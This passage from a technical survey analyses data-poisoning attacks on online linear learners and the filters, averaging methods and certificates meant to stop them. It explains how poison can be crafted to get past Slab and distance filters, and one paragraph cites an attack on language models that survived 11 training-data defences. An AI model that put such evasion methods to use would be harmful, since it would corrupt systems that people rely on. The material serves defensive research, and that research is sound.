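The attacker picks γ so that the first and longest point stays within the norm bound. The learner's update adds ηpx to the weights, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The remaining gap is then

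w* − w_new = (1 − ηγp)(w* − w)

The gap between the model and the target keeps its direction and shrinks by some fraction at every step. That fraction can't fall towards zero, because the model stays on the line segment between its starting point and the target, where p has a positive minimum. If every step multiplies the gap by at most c, with c below 1, then K points reduce a starting gap of D to at most Dc^K. Coming within ε of the target therefore takes at most log(D/ε) / log(1/c) points, which grows only as log(1/ε).

 

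For small R, the number of points is roughly proportional to 1/(ηR), so halving the allowed length R roughly doubles the number of points. The published theorem uses the length of w* where the proof requires D. If the target is the exact reverse of the clean model, D is twice the length of w*, so using D adds a fixed number of points.

Suppose the spam filter from earlier has weights (1, −1), the target is (−1, 1), η = 0.1 and R = 1. The last column below is for an attacker who sends points of length 1 in the same direction and shortens only the last one.

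| Goal | Simplistic attack | Full-length points |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse every prediction | 32 points | 22 points |
| Come within 0.01 of the target | about 320 | 67 |
| Come within 0.001 of the target | about 450 | 67 |

A norm bound only delays the attacker. The Simplistic attack slows down near the target because its points shrink as the gap closes. With full-length points, the model reaches the target exactly after 67 steps, so the logarithmic formula is an upper limit on the number of steps an attacker needs.

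### Which targets a filter blocks

The logistic update treats (x, −1) and (−x, +1) alike. Wang and colleagues therefore rewrite every accepted example with the label +1, reversing the features where the label was −1. Each update then adds a positive multiple of some accepted point to the weights, which leads to two conditions:

- If the rewritten set contains a line segment that starts at the origin and points from the clean model towards the target, the Simplistic attack works. The length of the segment takes the place of R.
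- If the rewritten set fits inside a convex set that contains no point in the direction from the initial model to the target, no number of poison points can produce the target. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Adding up positive multiples of points in such a set never gives a vector in the missing direction. Clean examples can't help the attacker, because they pass the same filter.

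In the two-dimensional task, suppose the learner starts from zero weights and the attacker wants a model that points along (−1, 0), which would reverse the predictions. With a Slab threshold of τ = 1, every accepted point has a rewritten first feature between 0.5 and 1.5. Every update raises the first weight, so the attacker can never make it negative. With τ = 3, the range is −0.5 to 2.5, so the attacker can send (−0.5, 0) with label +1 to lower the first weight as often as the budget allows.

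The change comes at τ = 2, where the filter begins to accept an input whose features are all zero. Operators can therefore quickly test whether an all-zero input lies inside the feasible set for either label, not just on its edge. If it does, the filter also accepts short inputs in every direction, and the attacker can approach any target quickly. The test assumes the operator has centred the data by subtracting the overall average, as Wang and colleagues did.

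The same test shows why Slab can be much stronger than the distance filter when there are many features. In two dimensions, the distance filter rejects an all-zero input if τ is below 1, and a threshold just under 1 keeps 86% of clean examples. With 50 features that vary by the same amount, a typical clean example lies about 3.5 from its centre, so any threshold loose enough to keep half the clean data also accepts an all-zero input. Slab ignores the 49 irrelevant directions, so it can still reject that input while keeping 95% of clean examples.

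Ignoring those directions also lets an attacker do damage along them. Suppose the two-dimensional learner starts with weights (0.5, 0) and η = 0.1, and Slab uses τ = 1. The attacker sends 35 copies of (0.5, 1) with label +1, all of which pass the filter. The weights move to about (1, 1) and the error rises from 2.3% to 7.9%, so proving that an attacker cannot reach one target does not limit the damage.

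When a feasible set satisfies neither condition, the speed of an attack can vary enormously. Wang and colleagues give an example with one feature, η = 1, a starting weight of 0.5 and a target of 1. An attacker who can choose any input needs one point, x = 1.629. If the filter accepts only x = 10, the model already fits the poisoned point, so each update barely changes the weight. The paper's lower limit is 8 points, but computing every update gives a total of more than 200. If the filter accepts only x = 20, the paper's limit is 551 points and the full count is about 1.2 million. If it accepts only x = 2.5, the first point pushes the weight past the target to 1.058, and the attacker can never bring it back to 1.

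Whether the trusted-labeller filter stops an attack depends on the labelling rule. If the labeller applies a correct linear rule, every accepted example pushes the model towards that rule, so the attacker can't reverse it. But if the labeller marks all nearly blank messages as legitimate, the feasible set contains short inputs in every direction with the same label, and the Simplistic attack works. Wang and colleagues did not test this filter because they had no suitable labelling function for their data.

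### When clean data teach faster than poison misleads

These conditions concern the final model. Clean examples matter more when an attacker wants errors throughout the stream, because they keep repairing the model between poison points. Wang and colleagues prove how much they matter for the easy and hard tasks described earlier, both with η = 1, zero starting weights and inputs of length at most 1.

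In the easy task, the model is a single weight w, and it is right whenever w is positive. Every clean example raises w and every poison point lowers it. The proof has three steps:

1. A poison point that arrives while w is zero or positive can lower it to −0.5 at most.
2. From anywhere between −0.5 and 0, one clean example makes w positive again. Further poison can push w lower, but each point lowers it by at most 0.5, while each clean example raises it by at least 0.5.
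3. Every run of errors must therefore contain at least as many poison points as clean examples.

Apart from a possible error on the first example, the number of clean examples the model gets wrong can't exceed the number of poison points, which is why the limit given earlier is 10%. The attacker can reach one error per poison point by alternating poison with clean examples. Spacing the poison evenly, one point after every ten clean examples, would cause no errors, because the first ten clean examples raise w to about 2.3 and a poison point then lowers it by only 0.9.

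In the hard task, each clean example raises one of the 10,000 weights, and the model classifies the example correctly only if that weight is positive. After every ten clean examples, the attacker looks for 1,000 weights that are zero or higher and sends a point with −1/√1000 in each of those positions and zeros elsewhere. If fewer than 1,000 weights qualify, the attacker sends an all-zero point.

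The proof tracks the sum of all the weights over one million clean examples and 100,000 poison points:

1. Each non-zero poison point lowers the sum by at least √1000/2, or about 15.8. Each clean example raises it by at most 0.52.
2. No weight ever falls below −1/√1000, because the attacker never lowers a negative weight. The sum therefore stays above −400.
3. If the attacker had found 1,000 suitable weights more than 40,000 times, the sum would have ended below −100,000, which is impossible.
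4. So in at least 60,000 of the 100,000 rounds, fewer than 1,000 weights were zero or higher. The model was then right about fewer than one feature in ten.
5. Those rounds contain at least 600,000 clean examples. With probability above 0.99, the model gets at least 500,000 of them wrong.

The difference lies in how often clean data correct each weight. In the hard task, each feature appears about once in 10,000 clean examples. In that time the attacker sends 1,000 points, each of which can lower 1,000 weights, which is enough to lower every weight 100 times. Undoing one clean example takes only about 16 to 32 of those reductions. Because the attacker can do far more than it needs to, tracing the updates gives an error of around 90%, well above the 50% in the proof.

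In the hard task, a norm bound fails to stop the attack, but Slab would reject this particular poison. If all features are equally common, every clean example has a Slab score of zero, while the poison has a score of 0.0065. The attacker could instead lower some weights and raise others so that the changes nearly cancel along the line between the centres. The proof therefore doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do against Slab.

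### Tests on four data sets

Wang and colleagues tested the norm bound, the distance filter and Slab on four data sets. They varied the threshold and gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. The table gives the budgets for the tests on the final model.

| Data set | Features | Clean stream | Poison points | Poison per 100 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 9 | 400 | 80 | 20 |
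| IMDB film reviews | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| MNIST digits, 1 and 7 | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bags and sandals | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1.25 |

The norm bound held attackers back only when R was very small, and a slight increase let them move the model quickly. The distance filter blocked the attacks at low thresholds and let them through at higher ones, as the geometric conditions predict. Slab was strong on every data set except the film reviews, where a loose threshold let the attacks succeed.

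A filter that passes a test with a small budget and a small step size may only be delaying the attack. At the original step sizes of 0.01 or 0.05, attacks often fell short of the target even under filters that should in theory let them succeed, because 80 to 200 small steps were too few. When the researchers raised the step size to 1, the attacks reached the target under those filters but still failed where the target is theoretically unreachable.

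In the tests that measured errors along the stream, 10% of the examples were poisoned. The filters were highly effective on the easier data sets, and on the harder ones they ranked in the same order as in the tests on the final model. With 20% poison, the error was high under the norm bound, low under Slab, and usually below the percentage of poisoned examples under the distance filter. The breast cancer data were the hardest to attack and the film reviews the easiest.

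Filters that are too tight also reduce accuracy. When the researchers filtered clean examples as well, accuracy was low at the smallest thresholds because the learner discarded most of the data it needed. Accuracy was usually best at moderate thresholds. In these tests, Slab protected well at thresholds that discarded 20 to 30% of the clean data. An operator can choose such a threshold from clean data alone, without knowing what the attacker will do.

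### Rejecting examples that contradict the model

A filter can also use the model's own predictions. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (ESANN 2019), Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González proposed rejecting any example whose label is too unlikely under the current model. They tested a cut-off of 0.1 on a logistic classifier for all ten MNIST digits, which learned in batches of 32. The attacker supplied 10% of the data and tried to make the model confuse 6s with 9s. The attack raised the error between those digits from 12% to 25% without the rule, and had no effect with it. The rule did no visible harm when there was no attacker.

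However, the attack was not designed to get past the rule, and evading it looks easy. In a two-class problem, an all-zero input gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so the rule accepts short inputs in every direction. It also accepts the earlier attack that reversed the spam filter with twelve copies of (−1, 1). With weights (1, −1), the filter gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.119, just above the cut-off, and each copy raises that probability.

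The rule does slow an attack on a more confident model. With weights (5, −5), the attacker would have to shrink the same point to about a fifth of its size. Collinge and colleagues accept that the rule would force attackers to be subtler and more persistent, and that a higher cut-off would make it harder for the learner to adapt to real changes. A new spam campaign often first appears as examples that the model confidently gets wrong, and the rule discards them. The rule could also protect a successful attack from correction. If the weights reach (−2, 2), the model gives the correct label for (1, −1) a probability of 1.8%, so the learner rejects the example.

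Their other defence discards no data. It mixes the outputs of a fast learner, with a step size of 0.1, and a slow one, with a step size of 0.0001, and uses a separate set of 200 clean examples to set each learner's share. During an attack with 17% poison, the fast learner's share fell from 92% to 8%, which reduced the damage, and it returned to 92% once that learner had recovered. This defence suits short bursts of poison, because a long attack would eventually move the slow learner too.

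### Fitting the filter on data the attacker can reach

The theory for Slab and the distance filter assumes that the operator computes the class centres from clean data. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by adding 5, 10 or 20 poison points for every 100 clean examples used to fit the filter. At 20, the distance filter failed completely on both image data sets and the film reviews. On every data set, Slab still gave high accuracy at some threshold. But an operator without clean data would have trouble finding that threshold, and the test used only a version of the Simplistic attack against the learner.

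The two-dimensional task shows how Slab could fail. Suppose the norm bound R is 3, and the attacker adds 20 poison points per 100 clean examples in each class, placed at (−3, 0) with label +1 and at (3, 0) with label −1. The estimated centre of the positive class moves from (1, 0) to (0.33, 0). An all-zero input is now closer to the estimated centre than an average clean example is, so any threshold that accepts the average clean example also accepts the all-zero input. Slab fails in this way once there is more than one poison point for every seven clean examples. Reducing R to 1.5 raises that limit to one in four, so a norm bound helps protect Slab.

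Offline results confirm the danger of estimating the filters' centres from poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues combined the Slab and distance filters on MNIST 1s and 7s and let the attacker add 30% poison. With the true centres, they could guarantee an error of at most about 7%. With centres estimated from the poisoned data, their attack raised the error to 40%. At 5% poison or less, they could still guarantee that the filters protected this data set.

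Keeping the original clean centres can also make the filter reject clean examples when the data change. Suppose the positive class in the two-dimensional task moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0). A Slab filter with τ = 1 and the old centres would accept 16% of the class's clean examples, down from 68%. The operator has to refit the filter to keep learning, but the new data may contain poison. The 2019 experiments used data sets without such changes, so they don't measure this problem.

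### Attacks designed to pass the filters

The strongest evidence against Slab comes from offline learning. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poison to pass five filters, including Slab and the distance filter. The operator used one filter at a time and discarded 5% of each class. With 3% poison, the error of a linear support vector machine rose from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews.

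The attacks search for the most damaging points that satisfy the distance and Slab limits, then place many copies close together. Clustering defeats filters that look for isolated examples, since each poison point has others nearby. In theory, using copies doesn't weaken the attack. For logistic regression and support vector machines, Koh and colleagues prove that any model an attacker can produce with many different poison points can also be produced with copies of just two, one per class, if the feasible set for each class is convex and fixed. Slab reduced the damage by only a few percentage points.

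These results seem to contradict Slab's success in the online tests, but the conditions differ. A filter that discards 5% of the data is looser than one that discards 20 to 30%. The number of features also matters, because more features leave more directions that Slab doesn't check. Steinhardt and colleagues had already raised the IMDB error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, against filters that used the true centres. Their version of the reviews had 89,527 word counts as features, whereas the online tests used 100 features from a separate text model.

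Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, found that even without a filter, the damage from poisoning depends heavily on the data set. With 3% poison, the best known attacks raised the offline error by less than four percentage points on MNIST 1s and 7s but by more than 30 on Enron. Data sets were more resistant when the classes were far apart relative to their spread and when the feasible set was small along the direction the classifier uses. On Enron, Slab and the distance filter together shrank the feasible set in that direction, but the attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without them.

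A filter can therefore look good offline simply because the data were hard to poison. This is less of a concern in the online tests, where attacks on the MNIST digits succeeded under a loose norm bound but failed under Slab. However, the attack by Koh and colleagues used in those tests was the offline one, and it proved ineffective there. The other attacks took the filter into account, but none combined the 2018 search methods with the online update rule. Slab's results on streams are encouraging, but they come from a few attacks and four data sets.

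Later work suggests looking at an example's effect on training as well as its features. Sever, an offline filter, looks for examples whose gradients stand out along a shared direction. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Sever greatly reduced the effect of a new attack on MNIST that had withstood another filter. The researchers expected that an attacker would need to redesign the poison to get past Sever. Sever compares gradients across a whole training set, so a streaming learner would have to buffer examples before using them.

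Some poisoned data may contain nothing a filter can detect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper recommends adding checks on the model's internals and audits after training. The attack doesn't involve streams or linear classifiers.

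## Learners built to limit any example's influence, and provable bounds

Filters act on the data before the learner uses it. An operator can also change the learner so that each example has less influence, or prove a limit on the damage any attacker could do.

### Predicting with an average of recent models

In 2018, Wang and Chaudhuri recommended methods in which no single classifier depends heavily on a few examples. Their suggestion leaves the updates alone but predicts with the average of the second half of the models so far:

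w̄ₜ = (2/t)(w_{t/2} + … + wₜ)

Averaging the models is usually meant to produce one that converges faster and varies less than the latest model. According to *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026), it often does both because it smooths out the noise in individual updates.

The influence formula estimates how much averaging would help against poison. With a constant step size, an example's effect has faded by different amounts across the 200 models in an average, so no example can have an influence above 1/(200h). The values in the next table are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments, for a stream of 400 examples with h = 1.

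| Step size | Largest single influence: last model | Average | Best block of 40: last model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Constant, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Fast decay, 0.25/t | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Averaging helps a lot when the steps are large, because the last model then depends almost entirely on the last few dozen examples. The 2018 digit experiment used a constant step size of 0.005, at which the last model already reflects several hundred examples, so averaging adds little.

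Under fast decay, averaging slightly increases the attacker's influence. The attacker does best by poisoning the start of the stream, and the effect of those early examples has faded less in the older models than in the last one. Averaging would therefore not fix the schedule that Wang and Chaudhuri considered especially vulnerable.

Averaging also does little against poison spread evenly over the stream. With a constant step size, the influences of all the examples still add up to about 1/h. At η = 0.1, the total is 1.00 with or without averaging. At η = 0.005, averaging lowers it from 0.87 to 0.77, but only because the average includes older models, which depend more on the starting weights.

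The price is slower adaptation. If the data change after 1,000 examples, the average includes models from before the change until example 2,000.

No one seems to have since tested averaging against the 2018 attacks. The closest evidence comes from test-time adaptation, where Nguyen and Nguyen found that averaging a network's weights weakened a backdoor but did not remove it.

### A limit on every possible strategy

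Testing a learner against a few attacks can't rule out a more damaging attack. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can do more than a given amount of damage. Bose and colleagues derived a certificate for their attacker, who sees everything so far and, with probability ε, may replace each arriving example with any point in the feasible set.

The proof uses a function V that assigns a number to every possible model. Let w be the current model, z the attacker's choice and w′ the next model. Define B as the largest value, over all w and z, of

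f(w) + E[V(w′)] − V(w)

where E is the average over the random choice between clean and poisoned data. The long-run average damage can't exceed B, for any choice of V:

1. At every step, the damage f(w) is at most B minus the expected change in V.
2. Over T steps, the changes in V cancel except at the two ends. The expected total damage is therefore at most TB plus the starting value of V minus its expected final value.
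3. Dividing by T leaves B plus a remainder that shrinks to zero if V is bounded.

Knowing the history does not let the attacker exceed this bound, because B already allows for the worst current model and the worst next point. Bose and colleagues reach the same result through linear programming duality, a standard way to turn a maximisation problem into a minimisation problem that bounds it. Every V gives a valid bound, so the operator looks for the V that gives the lowest one. Under certain technical conditions, the lowest bound equals the damage done by the best attack.

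### Working out the bound for an average

The simplest case is a learner that estimates the average of a stream of numbers with the update w′ = (1 − η)w + ηz. Suppose the true average is 0, the clean numbers have variance 1, and 10% of arrivals are poison points between −3 and 3. The damage is the squared error, w².

Take V(w) = Aw², where A is a number still to be chosen. The quantity to maximise becomes

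w² − Aη(2 − η)w² + 2Aη(1 − η)εwz + Aη²(εz² + 1 − ε)

If A is greater than 1/(η(2 − η)), the negative term outweighs the others for large w, so the maximum is finite. The worst z is 3 when w is positive and −3 when w is negative. Choosing A to minimize the maximum gives A ≈ 93 for η = 0.01 and A ≈ 7.5 for η = 0.1.

| Step size | Squared error without attack | Attacker always sends 3 | Upper bound for any attacker |
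|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.231 |

With small steps, the bound is about 8% above the damage from a very simple attack, so an attacker gains almost nothing by watching the model. With larger steps, the estimate sometimes crosses zero by chance. An attacker who then switches to −3 raises the average squared error from 0.18 to roughly 0.2.

As the step size shrinks, the bound approaches 0.09, because poison can shift the average of the data by up to 0.3 and no step size can undo that shift. In this example, the bound also holds for short streams if the learner starts at the true average, because V then starts at its lowest value.

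Bose and colleagues solve the same problem in many dimensions, where A becomes a matrix. Their theorem has a sign error in the term for the limit on the attacker's points (ν). No values satisfy its conditions as printed, so code must use +ν instead of −ν.

### Adding noise as a defence

Their mean-estimation learner can also add random noise to each update. The operator tunes the noise's size and shape to minimise the clean error plus κ times the bound, where κ is the weight given to robustness. In a 20-dimensional test, they tuned the noise on 10 randomly drawn distributions and measured the error on 50 others. They report that the tuned noise did much better than no defence.

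This result is hard to reconcile with the theory. In the one-dimensional case, noise with variance v adds Aη²v to the published bound, and A has to be positive, so the bound is lowest with no noise. The same holds in many dimensions. Noise can't lower the true worst case either, because the update is linear and independent noise adds to the squared error. Someone would need to reproduce the experiment before an operator could rely on it.

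Noise also reduces accuracy more than the paper's formula implies. The formula gives the clean error as η²v, which includes only the noise from the latest update. Noise from earlier updates stays in the model too, so noise actually contributes ηv/(2 − η), which is about 50 times as much at η = 0.01.

### Bounds for linear classifiers

For classification, Bose and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), instead of the logistic loss. The hinge loss is zero when an example is far enough on the right side of the boundary, and then only the regulariser changes the weights. Each input vector has length at most 1.

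The regulariser keeps the length of the weights below 1/λ, which limits the region to search for the worst model. The calculation gives one result for when the attacker's point changes the weights and another for when the point falls outside the margin and leaves them unchanged, and the bound is the larger of the two. To keep the problem solvable, the method also lets each clean example count as partly inside the margin, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

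The damage is the average hinge loss, not the error rate. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound of 0.2 would guarantee an error rate of at most 20%, but a bound above 1 would not limit the error rate at all.

The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A pretrained network converted each image into features, which the researchers reduced to 30 dimensions. They set ε at 1% to 5% and compared the bounds with three attacks: one large gradient step on the poison point, several small steps, and a label flip. The loss under the strongest attack was always below the bound.

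The paper plots the gap between the bound and the strongest attack but doesn't give its numerical values. The best possible attack lies in that gap, so a wide gap could mean either a loose bound or weak attacks. None of the three attacks optimizes more than one update ahead. That may matter less here than in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, because this attacker faces no penalty for altering data and can't choose when to act.

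Another test used HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of language-model responses. The learner used features of the text to predict how helpful or correct a response was. With badly chosen settings, the bounds were high and the attacks did more damage, which suggests that the bounds can help an operator compare settings even when they aren't tight.

### Choosing regularisation with the bound

The operator of a new stream doesn't know its distribution, so Bose and colleagues choose the step size η and regularisation strength λ on related tasks. For a classifier to distinguish 1s from 7s, they used four other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. They tried 25 combinations of η and λ to minimise the sum of clean loss and κ times the bound, and set κ on held-out data.

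A larger λ puts a tighter limit on the poison's direct effect on the weights. Each poison point adds at most η to the length of the weights, and the regulariser removes a fraction ηλ of that addition at every later update. The poison's direct contribution therefore has an average length of at most ε/λ. With 5% poison (ε = 0.05), this bound is 0.83 at λ = 0.06, the strongest setting tried, and 16.7 at λ = 0.003, the weakest.

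The same shrinkage also limits how much the learner can gain from clean data. If the weight vector is too short, clean examples stay inside the margin and the clean loss rises. The paper doesn't report how much clean accuracy the chosen settings lost on real data.

### What the random timing leaves out

The certificate assumes that the attacker can't choose when to send poison. At ε = 5%, the chance that any given run of 20 examples is all poison is about 1 in 10²⁶. An attacker who saves up 20 points and sends them together is therefore outside the threat model, even if those points are a tiny share of the stream. The bound limits only the average damage, so it can hold even if performance collapses briefly but is good the rest of the time. The certificate also assumes that the distribution of clean data doesn't change.

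Regret bounds for corrupted streams don't depend on random timing. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, give a learner whose regret grows in proportion to ‖u‖G(√T + k), where u is the comparison model, G is a known limit on gradient length, T is the number of rounds and k is the total corruption. They make no assumption about how the corruption arises, and their bound, unlike the ordinary ones for online gradient descent, measures regret on the true losses. If k grows in proportion to T, however, the average regret need not fall to zero.

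For losses that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) proves a bound in which the extra term from corruption is the sum of the squared corruptions. A hundred corruptions of size 0.1 therefore add a hundredth as much to the bound as one of size 10, although both total 10.

### Limiting when poison can arrive

An attacker who can create many accounts may be able to send any number of poison points, which makes a limit on K or ε unrealistic. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attack's timing instead. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. Within that time, the attacker can insert or remove any number of examples but can't forge their dates.

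The temporal aggregation defence trains a separate classifier for each period, such as a month, on the data from the last n periods. The latest k classifiers then vote on each input. An attack that began τ periods ago can affect only the last τ classifiers. An attack that lasted τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 classifiers, because each period's data helps train n classifiers.

Suppose 24 monthly classifiers vote, each trained on one month of data, and 18 choose the right label while 6 choose the same wrong one. Changing five votes would still leave a majority of 13 to 11, so an attack confined to five of those months couldn't change the answer. Changing six would produce a tie. Even if all 24 agreed, an attack that controlled 13 classifiers would win, so the guarantee can't extend much beyond half the voting period.

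Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 *HuffPost* headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. They retrained every month and tested on the next month's headlines. The baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, was 54.09% accurate, and a vote among 24 monthly classifiers was only slightly less accurate. For a sizable share of the headlines, the vote was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

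The effect of using old data depended on the topic. When a single classifier trained on 12 months of data instead of one month, accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%. Voting doesn't mix old and new data in one classifier, but old classifiers still vote and could outvote the recent ones in a stream where the labels' meaning changes quickly.

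Wang and Feizi's proof holds for every data set the attacker could produce within the time limit, including one built month by month by an attacker who watches the model, as long as the attack doesn't change what honest users submit. Bose and colleagues nevertheless describe this threat model as static, since it treats the poisoned data set as something the attacker creates all at once. The main difference between the two results is that Bose and colleagues limit average loss over an endless stream, whereas Wang and Feizi certify individual predictions. Wang and Feizi's check also works on data that may already contain poison, where it shows how early a past attack must have started, or how long it must have lasted, to change the prediction.

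Temporal aggregation suits a system that retrains in batches. A learner that carries its weights from one update to the next can't use it directly, because early poisoned examples could affect every later model. Such a learner would have to restart from clean weights each period.

### Certificates for gradient training

Other methods follow each training step to work out which models an attacker could produce. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each update, it calculates the range of gradients that weights within those limits could produce, allows for up to n changed examples in the batch, and widens the limits accordingly. If every model within the final limits classifies an input correctly, no permitted attack can change that answer. When the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, the learner must also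 clip each gradient. The calculation typically adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training.

This method covers an adaptive attacker. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the clean data, then allows for every permitted change, including changes chosen after seeing the current model. Sosnin and colleagues also describe a less conservative, probabilistic version. It assumes the attacker doesn't know the order of the data and that poison spreads evenly across batches, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses when to act.

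The interval method is a poor fit for online gradient descent, partly because it allows the attacker to change n examples in every batch. If each batch contains one example, the attacker can replace the whole stream even when n = 1.

Second, the calculated limits can widen while the real effect of the poison shrinks. With one weight, learning rate η and curvature h, each update multiplies a real displacement by 1 − ηh. The interval calculation pairs the highest weight with the gradient for the lowest, and the lowest weight with the gradient for the highest, so it multiplies the interval's width by 1 + ηh. With η = 0.005 and h = 1, after 400 updates a real displacement shrinks to 13%, while the interval becomes more than seven times as wide. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data.

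They also express training as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This version can apply a single budget to the whole data set, which matches the attacker who can make K changes. However, such problems are very hard to solve at scale, and this formulation can represent the hinge loss exactly but not the logistic loss.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents what it calls the first general framework for sound and complete certificates of ordinary training. A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it certifies every true one. For a fixed data order, an exact search over all permitted changes would also cover an adaptive attacker.

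Hu and Duan also assume an attacker who knows the current model. Besides the impossibility results described earlier, they prove that learners trained on a sequence of tasks can be defended against some attacks. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, the learner can still converge, however large each attack is, provided the learner detects and rejects the poisoned tasks.

Detection is difficult because a large update might come from a poisoned task or from a clean task repairing earlier damage. The test combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of all earlier tasks. For frequent attacks that add limited noise without shifting the average, a second defence sets the regulariser to make the model less sensitive to the features under attack. The guarantees for both defences describe what happens as the number of tasks grows, so neither guarantee limits the damage to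 a particular short stream.
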